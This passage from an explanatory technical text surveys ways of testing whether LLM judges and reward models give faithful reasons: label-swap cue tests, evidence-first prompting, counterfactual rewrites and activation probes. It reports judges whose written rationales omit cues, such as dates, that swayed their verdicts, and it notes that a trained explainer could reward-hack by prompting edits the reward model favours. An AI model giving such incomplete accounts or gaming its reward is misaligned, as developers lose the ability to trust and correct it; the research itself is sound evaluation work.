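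### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

The label swap can't show whether the "new" label attracted verdicts or the "old" one repelled them. For that, a developer needs a run without labels. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, include one among their five conditions:

- *Blind*: the judge sees no labels.
- *Truth*: each summary carries the correct label, "LLM" or "TradML" (a traditional summarising program).
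- *Flip*: the two labels change places.
- *Placebo*: the summaries carry credible badges that contain no information.
- *Reveal-After*: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and may revise its verdict.

Their judges, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of the same document. When one summary really came from a traditional program, the judges almost always preferred the language model's, whether or not the summaries were labelled. The researchers therefore ran most of their tests on two paraphrases by the same language model and labelled one of them as the work of a traditional program. Two people checked 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so there was little difference in quality to mask the effect of the labels.

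Tapwal and colleagues also looked at explanations in cases where the Flip verdict matched the Blind verdict. They used a model to convert each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two:

$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A large distance means that the judge reached the same verdict but worded its justification differently, as one would expect if it chose a side first and then came up with a justification.

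The researchers report average distances of about 0.75 to 0.81, which are hard to believe. Under their formula, a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5, and 0.81 requires −0.62. Two short English explanations of why the same summary is better should have similar embeddings, and therefore a positive cosine. The researchers may have used a different formula from the one they print.

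Even a correct figure would need careful interpretation, because a judge can change its wording without changing its reason, as with "covers more of the document" and "is more complete". A second measure checks whether the wording leans towards the description of the favoured label. Mistral-7B scored highest, at about 0.43, and three of the other judges scored 0.10 or less. So most of the rewriting, however much there was, did not echo the labels.

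### Writing the evidence before the preference

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. It must quote or cite the passages that support each note, and it may not give a verdict.
2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
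3. The scores add up to a verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

They compared it with a direct prompt, which asks for a verdict and a short explanation, and with a criteria prompt, which tells the judge to consider the same four criteria but does not fix any notes. The results for Gemma-2-9B, out of 1,000 pairs, are typical:

| Condition | Direct prompt: first / second / tie | Criteria prompt: first / second / tie | Proof-Before-Preference: first / second / tie |
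|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| Truth | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Flip | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

Under the direct prompt, Gemma went from a nearly even split to choosing the first summary every time once the labels appeared. The criteria prompt did not prevent the labels from changing its verdicts, since Gemma mostly declared ties without labels but rarely did so with them. With Proof-Before-Preference, the labels had almost no effect. In the Reveal-After condition, judges changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts after seeing the correct labels under the direct prompt, compared with 5 to 22 per cent under Proof-Before-Preference. Some of those revisions may have come from the invitation to look again. A run that invited judges to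 reconsider without revealing anything new would have measured this.

The remedy's stability comes mainly from ties. With the remedy, the five judges called 82 to 94 per cent of the unlabelled pairs ties. With the direct prompt they called none, even though its instructions allowed ties. A judge that called every pair a tie would never be swayed by labels, but it would be useless. These summaries are nearly identical, so a tie is usually the right answer and the remedy seems to correct a real fault. But the experiment does not show how well the remedy resists labels when one response is better and the judge has to choose. Standard preference training also needs a winner in each pair, so a developer who used this judge on close pairs would have to discard most of them.

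If Gemma preferred summaries with the "LLM" label, swapping the labels in the Flip condition should have moved its verdicts to the second summary. It still chose the first summary 800 times, compared with 540 without labels. Mistral-7B's count for the first summary rose from 550 without labels to 1,000 in both the Truth and Flip conditions. The labels clearly affected both models' verdicts, but the verdicts did not follow the "LLM" label when it moved, and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper's anchoring score, the share of the shift in verdicts that goes towards the favoured label, is 1.00 for the direct prompt under true labels and about zero under flipped ones.

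They report no confidence intervals and no repeats with different random seeds. The difference between 1,000 and 540 is too large for sampling error to matter much, but it comes from small, old judge models tested on one kind of task.

### What passing would prove

Tapwal and colleagues call stability under irrelevant cues a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for reliable explanations. It is certainly not sufficient. If a judge's verdicts stay the same when the dates are swapped, we know only that those dates did not matter on those pairs. If it picks the padded answer about boiling water whichever date that answer carries, the date is not the cause, but the compliment or the offer of help still could be. Passing the test with dates also provides no evidence about whether authorship cues affect the verdict, as Gemini's results on LitBench illustrate.

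Stability is necessary if the explanation must show that a verdict rests on quality alone, but not if it only has to be faithful. A judge that preferred newer answers and gave that as its reason every time would fail the stability test, even though its reasons were true.

A judge could also pass if its rationales mentioned the label whenever the label changed the verdict. That would be real evidence that its rationales can identify a cause of the verdict. But a label is a short sentence that is easy to repeat, while a friendly tone is spread across a whole response, so a rationale might mention the label's influence and omit the tone's. Developers could also train a judge to mention labels without making it any more likely to disclose other influences.

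Failing the test proves more than passing it, because when a verdict flips with the labels and neither rationale mentions them, both rationales have left out something that helped decide the outcome. The stated reasons may still be true but incomplete. For example, GPT-4o may have weighed clarity in every pair and used the date to decide the close ones. The omission is still a serious fault, because a developer who relied on the rationales would try to fix how the judge assesses clarity and leave its preference for recent dates untouched.

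### Verdicts that change by themselves

A flip after a swap shows that the label changed the verdict only if the judge would have repeated its verdict without the swap, and judges often do not. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.3 and 13.9 per cent of verdicts, respectively, went against the majority for that question. At temperature zero, with ten repeats, the figures fell to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. These figures may overstate the randomness, because the order of the responses varied between repeats and some flips could reflect a preference for one position. The response pairs were also deliberately close in quality.

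The chance that two single runs disagree is higher than these figures. If a judge gives the minority verdict on a pair 14 per cent of the time, two runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24 per cent. At 8 per cent, the chance is about 15 per cent. A developer who swapped the labels and counted every flip could therefore attribute to the labels changes that would have happened anyway.

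The net difference that Marioriyad and colleagues report handles this problem better than a simple count would, because random flips go in both directions and tend to cancel. Randomness is unlikely to explain a 30-point shift at temperature zero, but it could well explain small shifts. Gemini's 4-point shift on the LitBench dates could come from four flips in the same direction, and four random flips would all go the same way one time in eight. GPT-4o's 7-point shift in favour of "human" over "unknown" on ELI5 would be fairly convincing if it came from seven flips, all in the same direction. If it came from 17 flips one way and 10 the other, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

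Much of the instability comes from the sampling temperature. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that it contributed between 38 and 100 per cent of the variance between repeats in essay scoring, depending on the judge. Newer judges can be fairly steady when the temperature is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured repeat reliability for 16 judges, including models released in 2026. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

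A consistent judge can still respond to the wrong things. In the same study, Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 but also the strongest position bias of the judges. It chose the response in a given position at a rate 19 points away from an even split. Running such a judge repeatedly would only repeat the same bias.

A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt can still be inconsistent in other ways. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores contradicted its head-to-head choices in 23 per cent of cases. This figure includes cases where one format produced a tie and the other a preference. When the two formats conflict, the rationale for a score may praise the response that the judge rejects in the comparison. When Yagubyan rewrote the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.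 Swapping two labels also changes a prompt's wording, so a few verdicts could flip even if the judge attached no meaning to the labels.

A better cue test would measure this background directly. In an invented example, a developer has an AI judge compare 100 pairs twice with the same labels, and 6 verdicts change. Swapping two meaningless labels, such as file numbers, changes 9 verdicts. Swapping "new" and "old" changes 40, of which 35 favour the item labelled "new" and 5 the item labelled "old". The date therefore changes far more verdicts than repetition or rewording does. The developer can then read the 80 rationales from the 40 flipped pairs and count how many mention the date.

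### Judges that reason at length

The two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither examined long reasoning written before the verdict. Norman and colleagues included newer models but turned off their built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even. None of the experiments described here swapped the labels shown to a 2026 reasoning judge and recorded whether it mentioned them, so it is unclear whether such judges' stated reasons still differ from what drove their verdicts. Reasoning models can also be inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench judgement in all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases.

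The nearest evidence on current models concerns a different kind of cue. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14 judges had to accept or reject candidate answers. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the average rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, about as much as adding a deliberately persuasive one. The experiment had a good control, an empty explanation in the same format that gave no support to the answer. Judges accepted 10 per cent of the answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" when the explanation was empty, and 36 to 39 per cent when it was plausible.

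Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often when the answers came with an explanation, so susceptibility varies even among current judges. But unlike a false date, an explanation can contain real evidence about an answer. Also, a judge that resists misleading explanations may still write unfaithful ones.

Every cue test so far also depends on someone guessing which cue to try. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search that groups a model's inputs, proposes factors that might affect its decisions, and tests them in stages. It keeps the factors that change the model's decisions but never appear as a justification in its written reasoning. The worked example is Claude Sonnet 4 deciding on loan applications. This search would probably be harder to run on a judge, because two long answers to an open question have many more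 features to vary than a loan application does.

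## Testing a proposed reason by rewriting the response

A cue test shows whether a label beside a response changed the verdict, but most of the reasons judges give are about the response itself. Researchers test these reasons with counterfactual rewrites, in which an editor, usually another language model, changes one property of a response, such as its friendly tone, and keeps the rest the same as far as possible. If the judge rewards that property, adding it to the losing response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the winner should lower the winner's.

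Suppose a judge that scores responses one at a time gives the short answer about boiling water, A, a score of 1.0 and the padded answer, B, a score of 2.0. Adding B's compliment and offer of help to A raises A's score to 1.6, and deleting them from B lowers B's score to 1.3. Both scores move in the predicted direction, so the friendly phrases affected them. But neither edit alone changes the verdict, since 1.6 is still below 2.0 and 1.3 is still above 1.0. A developer who could see only the verdicts would miss the effect. The method therefore works best with judges that output a score, or at least a probability for each option.

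Researchers developed the three methods described here on reward models that stand in for human preferences. They need only the models' scores, so the methods would also work on a reward model trained on AI labels, though the success rates might differ.

### Rewriting along a fixed list of properties

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, listed 15 properties of responses, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness, helpfulness and verbosity. For each response in a pair, GPT-4o picked out the words relevant to each property and rewrote the response once per property, concentrating on those words. It made the preferred response worse and the other one better, and the reward model scored every new version. The researchers call a rewrite a counterfactual if it changes which response the reward model prefers, and a semifactual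 if it doesn't.

They tried this on three small reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. In a dataset about helpfulness, they found at least one rewrite of each response that reversed the model's preference in 80 per cent of pairs. They did so in 69 per cent of pairs in a dataset about harmlessness and 33 per cent in HelpSteer2, where the responses are much longer. Random rewrites and an older rewriting program reversed the preference for both responses in at most 26 per cent of pairs.

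The method can distinguish between two judges that agree on a verdict. In one pair, a user asked about a phone number, and two of the reward models preferred the response that withheld private information. The first model changed its verdict when GPT-4o rewrote that response to expose private details, but also when GPT-4o made it less appropriate in tone, less relevant or less assertive. The second changed its verdict only for the rewrites about sensitivity and informativeness. The second model's choice seems to have depended more on privacy, a difference that could not be seen in the original verdicts.

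An odd result on one pair can also lead to a wider test. Jiang and colleagues noticed that some scores rose when GPT-4o inserted "the hell" into a polite question such as "What do you mean?" They collected 110 such cases, and the worst of the five reward models they tried scored the ruder version higher in 75 per cent of them. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model near the top of RewardBench, still did so in 15 per cent.

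GPT-4o, the editor, was instructed to make the whole response better or worse as well as to change the named property, which makes it harder to credit an effect to that property. An edit for clarity could also remove an error, and the reward model might respond to that instead. The instructions define verbosity as how many relevant details a response has and whether it is too long, so GPT-4o could make an answer worse by either padding or cutting it, which makes the edit a poor test of whether B won because of its length.

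A property that often changes the verdict when removed from a winning response may also matter much less when added to a losing one. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 15 properties by how often each flipped the verdict, once for edits to winners and once for edits to losers. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Rewriting twice to cancel the editor's side effects

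Language models tend to tidy up any text they rewrite. If an editor corrects the spelling while it changes the tone, the score reflects both changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by having the editor reverse its own change. They then compare the two rewritten versions and leave the original out. For a response y that has the property, the estimated effect is

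$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

where Re(y, 0) is the response after the editor removes the property and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is the version after the editor puts it back. For a response without the property, the editor adds it first and then removes it. Averaging δ over many responses gives the average effect of the property on the reward.

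The researchers tested the method on a property that should not matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They planted typos only in the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model gave it −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, it wrote "Great to see some of my favorite stars", correcting every typo, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o restored the "It was", the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of zero. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers planted, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they planted more.

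The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

It relies on two assumptions. The editor's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the property, and the reward must be a sum in which the side effects have their own separate term:

$$r = f(w, z) + g(\xi)$$

Here w is the property (1 if present, 0 if absent), z is everything the editor leaves unchanged, and ξ is everything it changes by accident. The difference between the two rewrites is f(1, z) + g(ξ₂) − f(0, z) − g(ξ₁). If ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the g terms cancel on average, which leaves f(1, z) − f(0, z), the effect of the property.

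The first assumption may not hold for length. Lengthening an answer often adds facts, and shortening it often deletes them. Because these side effects depend on the direction of the edit, they don't cancel, and the estimated effect of length includes some of the effect of information. The boiling-water pair has the same ambiguity, since B is both longer and more informative. The second assumption fails if, for example, the reward model penalises a typo more heavily in a short answer than in a long one.

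Even so, the correction can change the result a great deal. In one example from ELI5, a short, carelessly typed answer about video games scored 0.117 with ArmoRM, the reward model with named dimensions. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite gave 0.147. The estimated gain from length is 0.038 if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but only 0.007 if the two rewrites are compared. Most of the apparent gain seems to have come from tidier prose, though the 0.007 figure could be too low if the shortened version was still longer than the original.

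Reber and colleagues found that length affected the scores of the reward models they tested much less than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggests. They argue that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Developers still have reason to check for it, because Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length persist. The two findings are compatible if length has a real effect that simple comparisons exaggerate. The two studies also tested different models.

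Some properties don't apply to a given response. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues advise reading samples of the rewrites and adjusting the instructions, and they concede that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

### Training a model to propose reasons

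Both methods need someone to name the property in advance, and neither will turn up a preference that nobody thought to list. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to read a pair of responses and propose its own reasons for the reward model's choice. They use the rewriting test to teach it which reasons to propose:

1. GPT-4o writes reasons for 4,825 pairs that the reward model has scored. The researchers fine-tune a small model, the explainer, to imitate them.
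2. The explainer generates four sets of reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers remove duplicates.
3. An AI editor adds the behaviour named in each reason to the losing response and removes it from the winner. The reward model scores both rewrites.
4. Reasons that pass in both directions form the preferred output for that pair, and an equal number of the others form the rejected output.
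5. The researchers train the explainer on these preferences with direct preference optimisation.

Before any rewriting, a language model checks that the named behaviour is clearly present in the winning response and absent or much weaker in the losing one. Reasons that fail this check are dropped. The model also quotes short phrases as evidence, and these guide the editor's changes.

One of the resulting explanations concerns the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model scored a worked solution that arrives at v = 24 above a bare answer of v = 4. Both are wrong, since v is −1. The explainer's first reason was that the higher-scoring response "provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process". Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6. If the edits changed little else, this reason is faithful,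 and it is also useful, because a developer can learn from it that this reward model gives higher scores to responses that appear to show their working, even when the result is wrong.

For the final test, He and colleagues took 300 new pairs and collected three reasons for each. They compared the explainer with GPT-4o, which proposed reasons without special training, and with a version of the preset-attribute method in which GPT-4o chose three properties from the list of 15. The results below are for a reward model called FsfairX and an explainer with 4 billion parameters.

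| Source of the reasons | Adding raised the loser's score | Removing lowered the winner's score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before step 5 | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after step 5 | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Training on the test results clearly helped, but even in the trained explainer's best result, over half of its reasons still failed. Across three reward models and three explainers, the share of reasons that passed in both directions ranged from 38.0 to 48.4 per cent. The advantage over GPT-4o was also smaller for another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, at about 6 points when the researchers repeated the training three times.

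The trained explainer saves work because it proposes reasons in a single pass, without rewriting the response. But the failure rate is so high that a developer would still have to test each reason before acting on it.

### What chance would give

Both tests are easy to pass because He and colleagues count any rise in the score after an addition, or any fall after a removal, as a success, however small. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, half of the additions and half of the removals would succeed, and a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests. The 48.4 per cent pass rate is well above that level, while the preset attributes' rate of 21.1 per cent is below it.

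The comparison with chance is less simple than that, because an initial check may have removed some reasons before the rewriting tests. For FsfairX, the trained explainer's rates correspond to 588, 527 and 436 successes out of 900, the total for three reasons on each of 300 pairs, so reasons that failed the check probably count as failures. That would explain why preset attributes succeeded on only 27 per cent of additions, when random changes would succeed on 50 per cent. A broad label such as "clarity" often applies to both responses, so it would often fail the check. If only 55 per cent of the preset attributes passed it, random edits would produce success rates of 27 per cent for additions but only 14 per cent for both tests, and the attributes' 21 per cent for both tests would be better than chance.

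The explainer's lead is ambiguous in the same way. Of its reasons that passed the addition test, 74 per cent also passed the removal test, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4o's reasons and 77 per cent for the preset attributes. We would see this pattern if training had mainly taught the explainer to name behaviours that clearly distinguish the two responses, without making the surviving reasons more likely to be real causes. Counting the reasons each method lost at the initial check would help to settle this.

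A pointless edit might also pass more often than a coin toss would. The winner is the response with the higher score, and part of that score may depend on accidents of wording that any rewrite would disturb. If so, winners' scores will tend to fall after any edit and losers' scores will tend to rise, an effect called regression to the mean. If pointless additions raised the loser's score 70 per cent of the time, and pointless removals lowered the winner's just as often, 49 per cent of meaningless reasons would pass both tests. The 70 per cent figure is hypothetical, but only a control could rule it out. He and colleagues made some random edits when they compared ways of rewriting, but they report only how an AI judge graded those edits, not how often they passed.

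The control would be a placebo edit, which rewords a response without changing the property in question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge's reaction to meaningful edits can't be interpreted without knowing how it reacts to irrelevant ones. If tested only on meaningful edits, a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would look perfectly sensitive. They asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9 per cent of the meaningful ones.

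### Edits that change more than one thing

An example from He and colleagues shows how a reason can pass both tests on doubtful evidence. A user asks why waves are always on land, and the proposed reason for the reward model's choice is that the winning response invites the user to specify the type of wave. When the editor replaced an irrelevant question in the losing response, "Are there water waves on the moon?", with one asking which type of wave the user meant, the score rose by 2.5. Because this edit also removed the irrelevant question, the rise may have little to do with the invitation. Deleting the invitation from the winning response was a cleaner edit, and it lowered that response's score by only 0.3.

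The effects of different edits can also overlap. In another pair, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has. The winner explains that it has none and scores 3.6, and the loser claims that it has four and scores −3.1. Three separate additions raised the loser's score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7. These gains total 12.8, nearly twice the gap of 6.7 between the two responses, so the reasons can't each account for a separate share of the gap. The additions may all have introduced some of the same correct information.

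Careful editing reduces the problem. On 50 pairs, He and colleagues compared their edits with edits made without the initial check and the quoted evidence. GPT-5-mini graded from 1 to 10 how well each edit changed only its target. For removals, the check and evidence raised the average grade from 8.0 to 9.3, and a second grader, GPT-4.1-mini, also preferred the edits made with them. But GPT-5-mini had written the edits that it graded, and a high grade doesn't guarantee that the reward model responded to the intended change.

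Training the explainer on the test's outcome creates a further risk. The explainer is rewarded for any reason that an AI editor can turn into a rise and a fall in the score, including one that prompts the editor to make some other change that the reward model scores highly. This would be a form of reward hacking. He and colleagues partly guarded against it by using one editor for training and another for the final test, but both came from OpenAI and may tend to make similar changes.

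### A true reason that does not change the outcome

A verdict can have several causes, so even a perfect edit that removes one may leave the others strong enough to sustain it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this in rule systems that decide requests, such as applications for public housing in the United States. Unlike AI judges, these systems have explicit rules, so a program can compute exactly which changes would reverse a decision.

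One family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified them. The explanation from a language model that saw the rules was that their assets were too high. This was true, but if they reduced their assets and applied again, they would be turned down because of the home. The case was typical of six of the seven rule systems, where correcting just one of two or more independent reasons for a refusal almost never reversed it. In the seventh, the reasons shared a common fact, so changing that fact removed all of them.

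Unlike a rule system, a reward model adds up many influences, and no single one has to be decisive. The practical problem is similar, however. A developer who learns that tone helped B to win, and then removes the judge's bias towards friendly phrases, may find that B still wins on length. A property may also have influenced the judge even if editing it doesn't flip the verdict, which is a reason to look at scores as well as flips.

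The direct solution is to test reasons in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three reasons can be combined in 7 ways and the 15 preset attributes in 32,767. An easier first step is to ask for a complete list of reasons. When Arunkumar V told models to name every rule behind a refusal, the share of explanations that could lead to a reversal rose by 14 to 61 percentage points in each of the 14 open models with room to improve. Asking the models to say what the applicant should change made almost no difference.

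### Grading explanations with another AI judge

He and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the reasons from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether they distinguished the two responses, had the right scope and pointed in the right direction. For FsfairX, the trained explainer's reasons averaged 1.65, GPT-4o's 1.29 and the preset attributes 0.75. In a separate test, an AI judge saw one reason at a time and picked the response that fitted it better. It picked the response the reward model preferred for 92 per cent of the trained explainer's reasons and 75 per cent of GPT-4o's.

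These grades measure whether a reason describes the winner correctly. They don't measure whether it is faithful, because the grader never saw how edits affected the score. "More thorough" would do well on both tests for the boiling-water pair.

The grades may not even be reliable as descriptions. Arunkumar V asked three LLM judges whether the reasons in explanations of refusals were correct, and they gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or a 5 out of 5. Most of the explanations cited a true reason, so high ratings were often deserved. But the judges were barely better than guessing at distinguishing those explanations from the rest. They were little better at identifying explanations that could lead to a reversal. Given one explanation that could and one that couldn't, they rated the first higher with a probability of 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

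The graders did better when Arunkumar V asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. The probability rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. Only the exact calculation showed which graders could be trusted with the question. Someone explaining an AI judge can usually make the change and run the judge again instead of asking a grader.

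A grader may also overlook exaggeration. In tests by Chen and colleagues, judges were 12 percentage points more likely to notice when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made more confident. The claims were scientific, but explanations can go wrong in the same way. A grader with this weakness might accept "the reward model strongly favours a friendly tone" when the evidence supports only "may slightly favour".

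### The padded answer, tested in full

A developer can now run a better test on the boiling-water pair. Before any edit, A scores 1.0 and B scores 2.0. The developer adds each of B's properties to A and removes it from B. The developer also makes a placebo edit that rewords one neutral sentence. All the scores are invented.

| Property | A after adding it | B after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo edit) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
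| Compliment and offer of help | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Longer explanation of air pressure, with no new facts | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Remark about pasta | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Every row passes in both directions, including the placebo, so a pass alone means nothing here. After subtracting the placebo's effect, the friendly phrases show a rise of 0.4 and a fall of 0.6, the longer explanation 0.1 and 0.2, and the remark about pasta 0.1 and 0. If results varied by 0.1 or 0.2 across several placebo edits, only the effect of the friendly phrases would be larger than that variation. The judge's stated reason, "more thorough", fits the explanation and the pasta remark much better than it fits the phrases, so it names at most a minor cause.

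None of these edits alone changes the verdict, but when the developer both removes the friendly phrases from B and shortens its explanation, B's score falls to 0.9 and A wins. Correcting the judge's preference for friendliness would therefore be worthwhile, but not enough to make it judge this pair correctly.

The developer also corrects B's figure for Denver from 90 °C to 95 °C, and B's score stays at 2.0. The judge gives no credit for the correct temperature, but the score doesn't show whether the judge missed the error or ignored it.

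## Reading the reasons from the judge's internal activations

To find out whether the judge missed B's wrong temperature or ignored it, a developer can look at the judge's activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. A language model computes several thousand of them for each token at every layer and uses them to produce the verdict. A rationale can omit whatever drove the verdict, as GPT-4o's rationales omitted the dates, but anything in the prompt can affect the verdict only through the activations. However, it is difficult to work out what these numbers mean.

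### Training a probe

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. To check the boiling-water judge, a developer could collect a few hundred answers, half of them with a wrong figure, run the judge on each, and save the activations h from one layer at the last token. The probe can be as simple as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where p is the predicted probability that the answer contains a wrong figure. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b and leaves the judge unchanged. If the probe then recognises wrong figures in new answers, including B, the judge's activations carry information about the error, and the fault probably lies in how the judge weighs it. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may take a form that such a simple classifier can't read.

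A successful probe shows only a correlation. If the wrong figures in the training set happened to appear in longer answers, the probe may have learned to detect length. Even a probe that does detect errors doesn't show that the judge took them into account. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, therefore distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode information from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. A probe can show only the first. Showing the second requires an intervention, in which researchers edit the activations while the judge is running. Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence for the first two, but they don't claim that the judges used what the probes found.

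### What the verdict leaves out

Mukherjee and Sitaram's main test used 50 open LLM judges and the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of response pairs with human labels. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks better on the surface, much as B does. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, even with each judge's verdicts averaged over both orders of the responses. On the easy pairs, the same judges' median agreement was 89 per cent.

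The researchers then trained a probe for each judge:

1. They ran the judge on every pair in both orders and saved its activations at the point where it was about to give its verdict.
2. They combined the two orders to cancel any preference for a position, and compressed the result to 48 numbers.
3. They trained a logistic regression to predict the human label from those numbers, and tested it on pairs left out of the training.

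These probes agreed with the human labels 84.6 per cent of the time. That figure overstates how much information about quality the activations contain, because always choosing the shorter answer is right for 79.9 per cent of these pairs. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent. The same procedure with shuffled labels gave 50.7 per cent, so some information about the better answer remained, though some of it could come from surface features that nobody measured.

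A second, simpler probe used one number per layer, the verdict the judge would have given if its computation had stopped there. Across eight benchmarks, it beat the judges' raw verdicts by 11.7 percentage points on average. The gain was largest on benchmarks where length predicts the human label and almost disappeared on the others. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length doesn't predict the label, averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders did slightly better than the probe and needed no labels. Probes also transferred poorly between benchmarks. One trained on LLMBar and applied unchanged to RewardBench 2 lost 29 points.

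Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried judges that score one answer at a time against a rubric, using two sets of human scores for answers in Indian languages. As they had predicted, probes gave no advantage there, because a judge scoring a single answer makes no comparison that length or position could distort. But the judges' own scores had a correlation of about zero with the human scores, so the result is weak evidence about rubric judges whose scores do match human scores.

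A probe is useful for training only if its labels are better than the judge's. On a test of 80 LLMBar pairs, a small policy preferred the better answer 46.3 per cent of the time when trained on one judge's verdicts, 78.7 per cent when trained on the probe's labels, and 82.5 per cent when trained on people's labels. Length alone predicts about 80 per cent of LLMBar's labels, so the policy may have learned mainly to favour short answers. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels helped by no more than 3 points.

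The interventions covered 41 of the judges. In one, the researchers copied activations from a run with the two answers swapped into the original run and checked whether the verdict flipped. The median point at which it first flipped was 58 per cent of the way up the layers. The verdict could not be read directly from the activations until about 91 per cent of the way up, so the middle layers help determine the verdict well before it can be read.

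Other edits targeted known biases. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut the preference for one position by 33 to 54 per cent, while switching off random heads cut it by about 3 per cent. Removing the direction in the activations that represents length changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. This shows that the length direction was a cause of the judges' preferences, but removing it did not improve agreement with human labels.

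These experiments also showed that direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, is unreliable. It estimates how much each component adds to the output without editing anything. Its ranking of the components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking from removing them, because 82 per cent of the biased effect passed through other components first. An explanation based on this shortcut could identify the wrong part of the network.

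### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only a property that someone has named and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without such labels. It is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a much longer vector z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. One common version is

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

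The encoder, on the left, computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k strongest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, then adds up the results and the constant vector b. The loss is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) used an older version, which penalizes the sum of the feature strengths instead of fixing the number of active features. The paper applied it to policies, to estimate what they had learned from feedback.

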